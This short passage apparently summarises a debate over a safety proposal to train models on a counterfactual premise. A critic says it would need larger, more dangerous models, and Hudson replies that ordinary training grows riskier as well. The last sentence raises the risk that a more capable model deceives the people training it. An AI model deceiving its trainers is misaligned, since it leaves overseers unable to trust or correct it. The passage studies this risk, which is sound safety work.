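One critic thought the plan made little sense because ordinary training already gets useful work out of models, while getting work of the same quality with a counterfactual premise might take a much larger model. Developers would have to agree not to use the smaller model fully and wait for the larger one, which would be more dangerous because it was more capable. Hudson mostly agreed about current models but expected developers to build the larger ones anyway. Hudson argued that ordinary training would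 also be riskier by then, because a more capable model is more likely to deceive the people training it.
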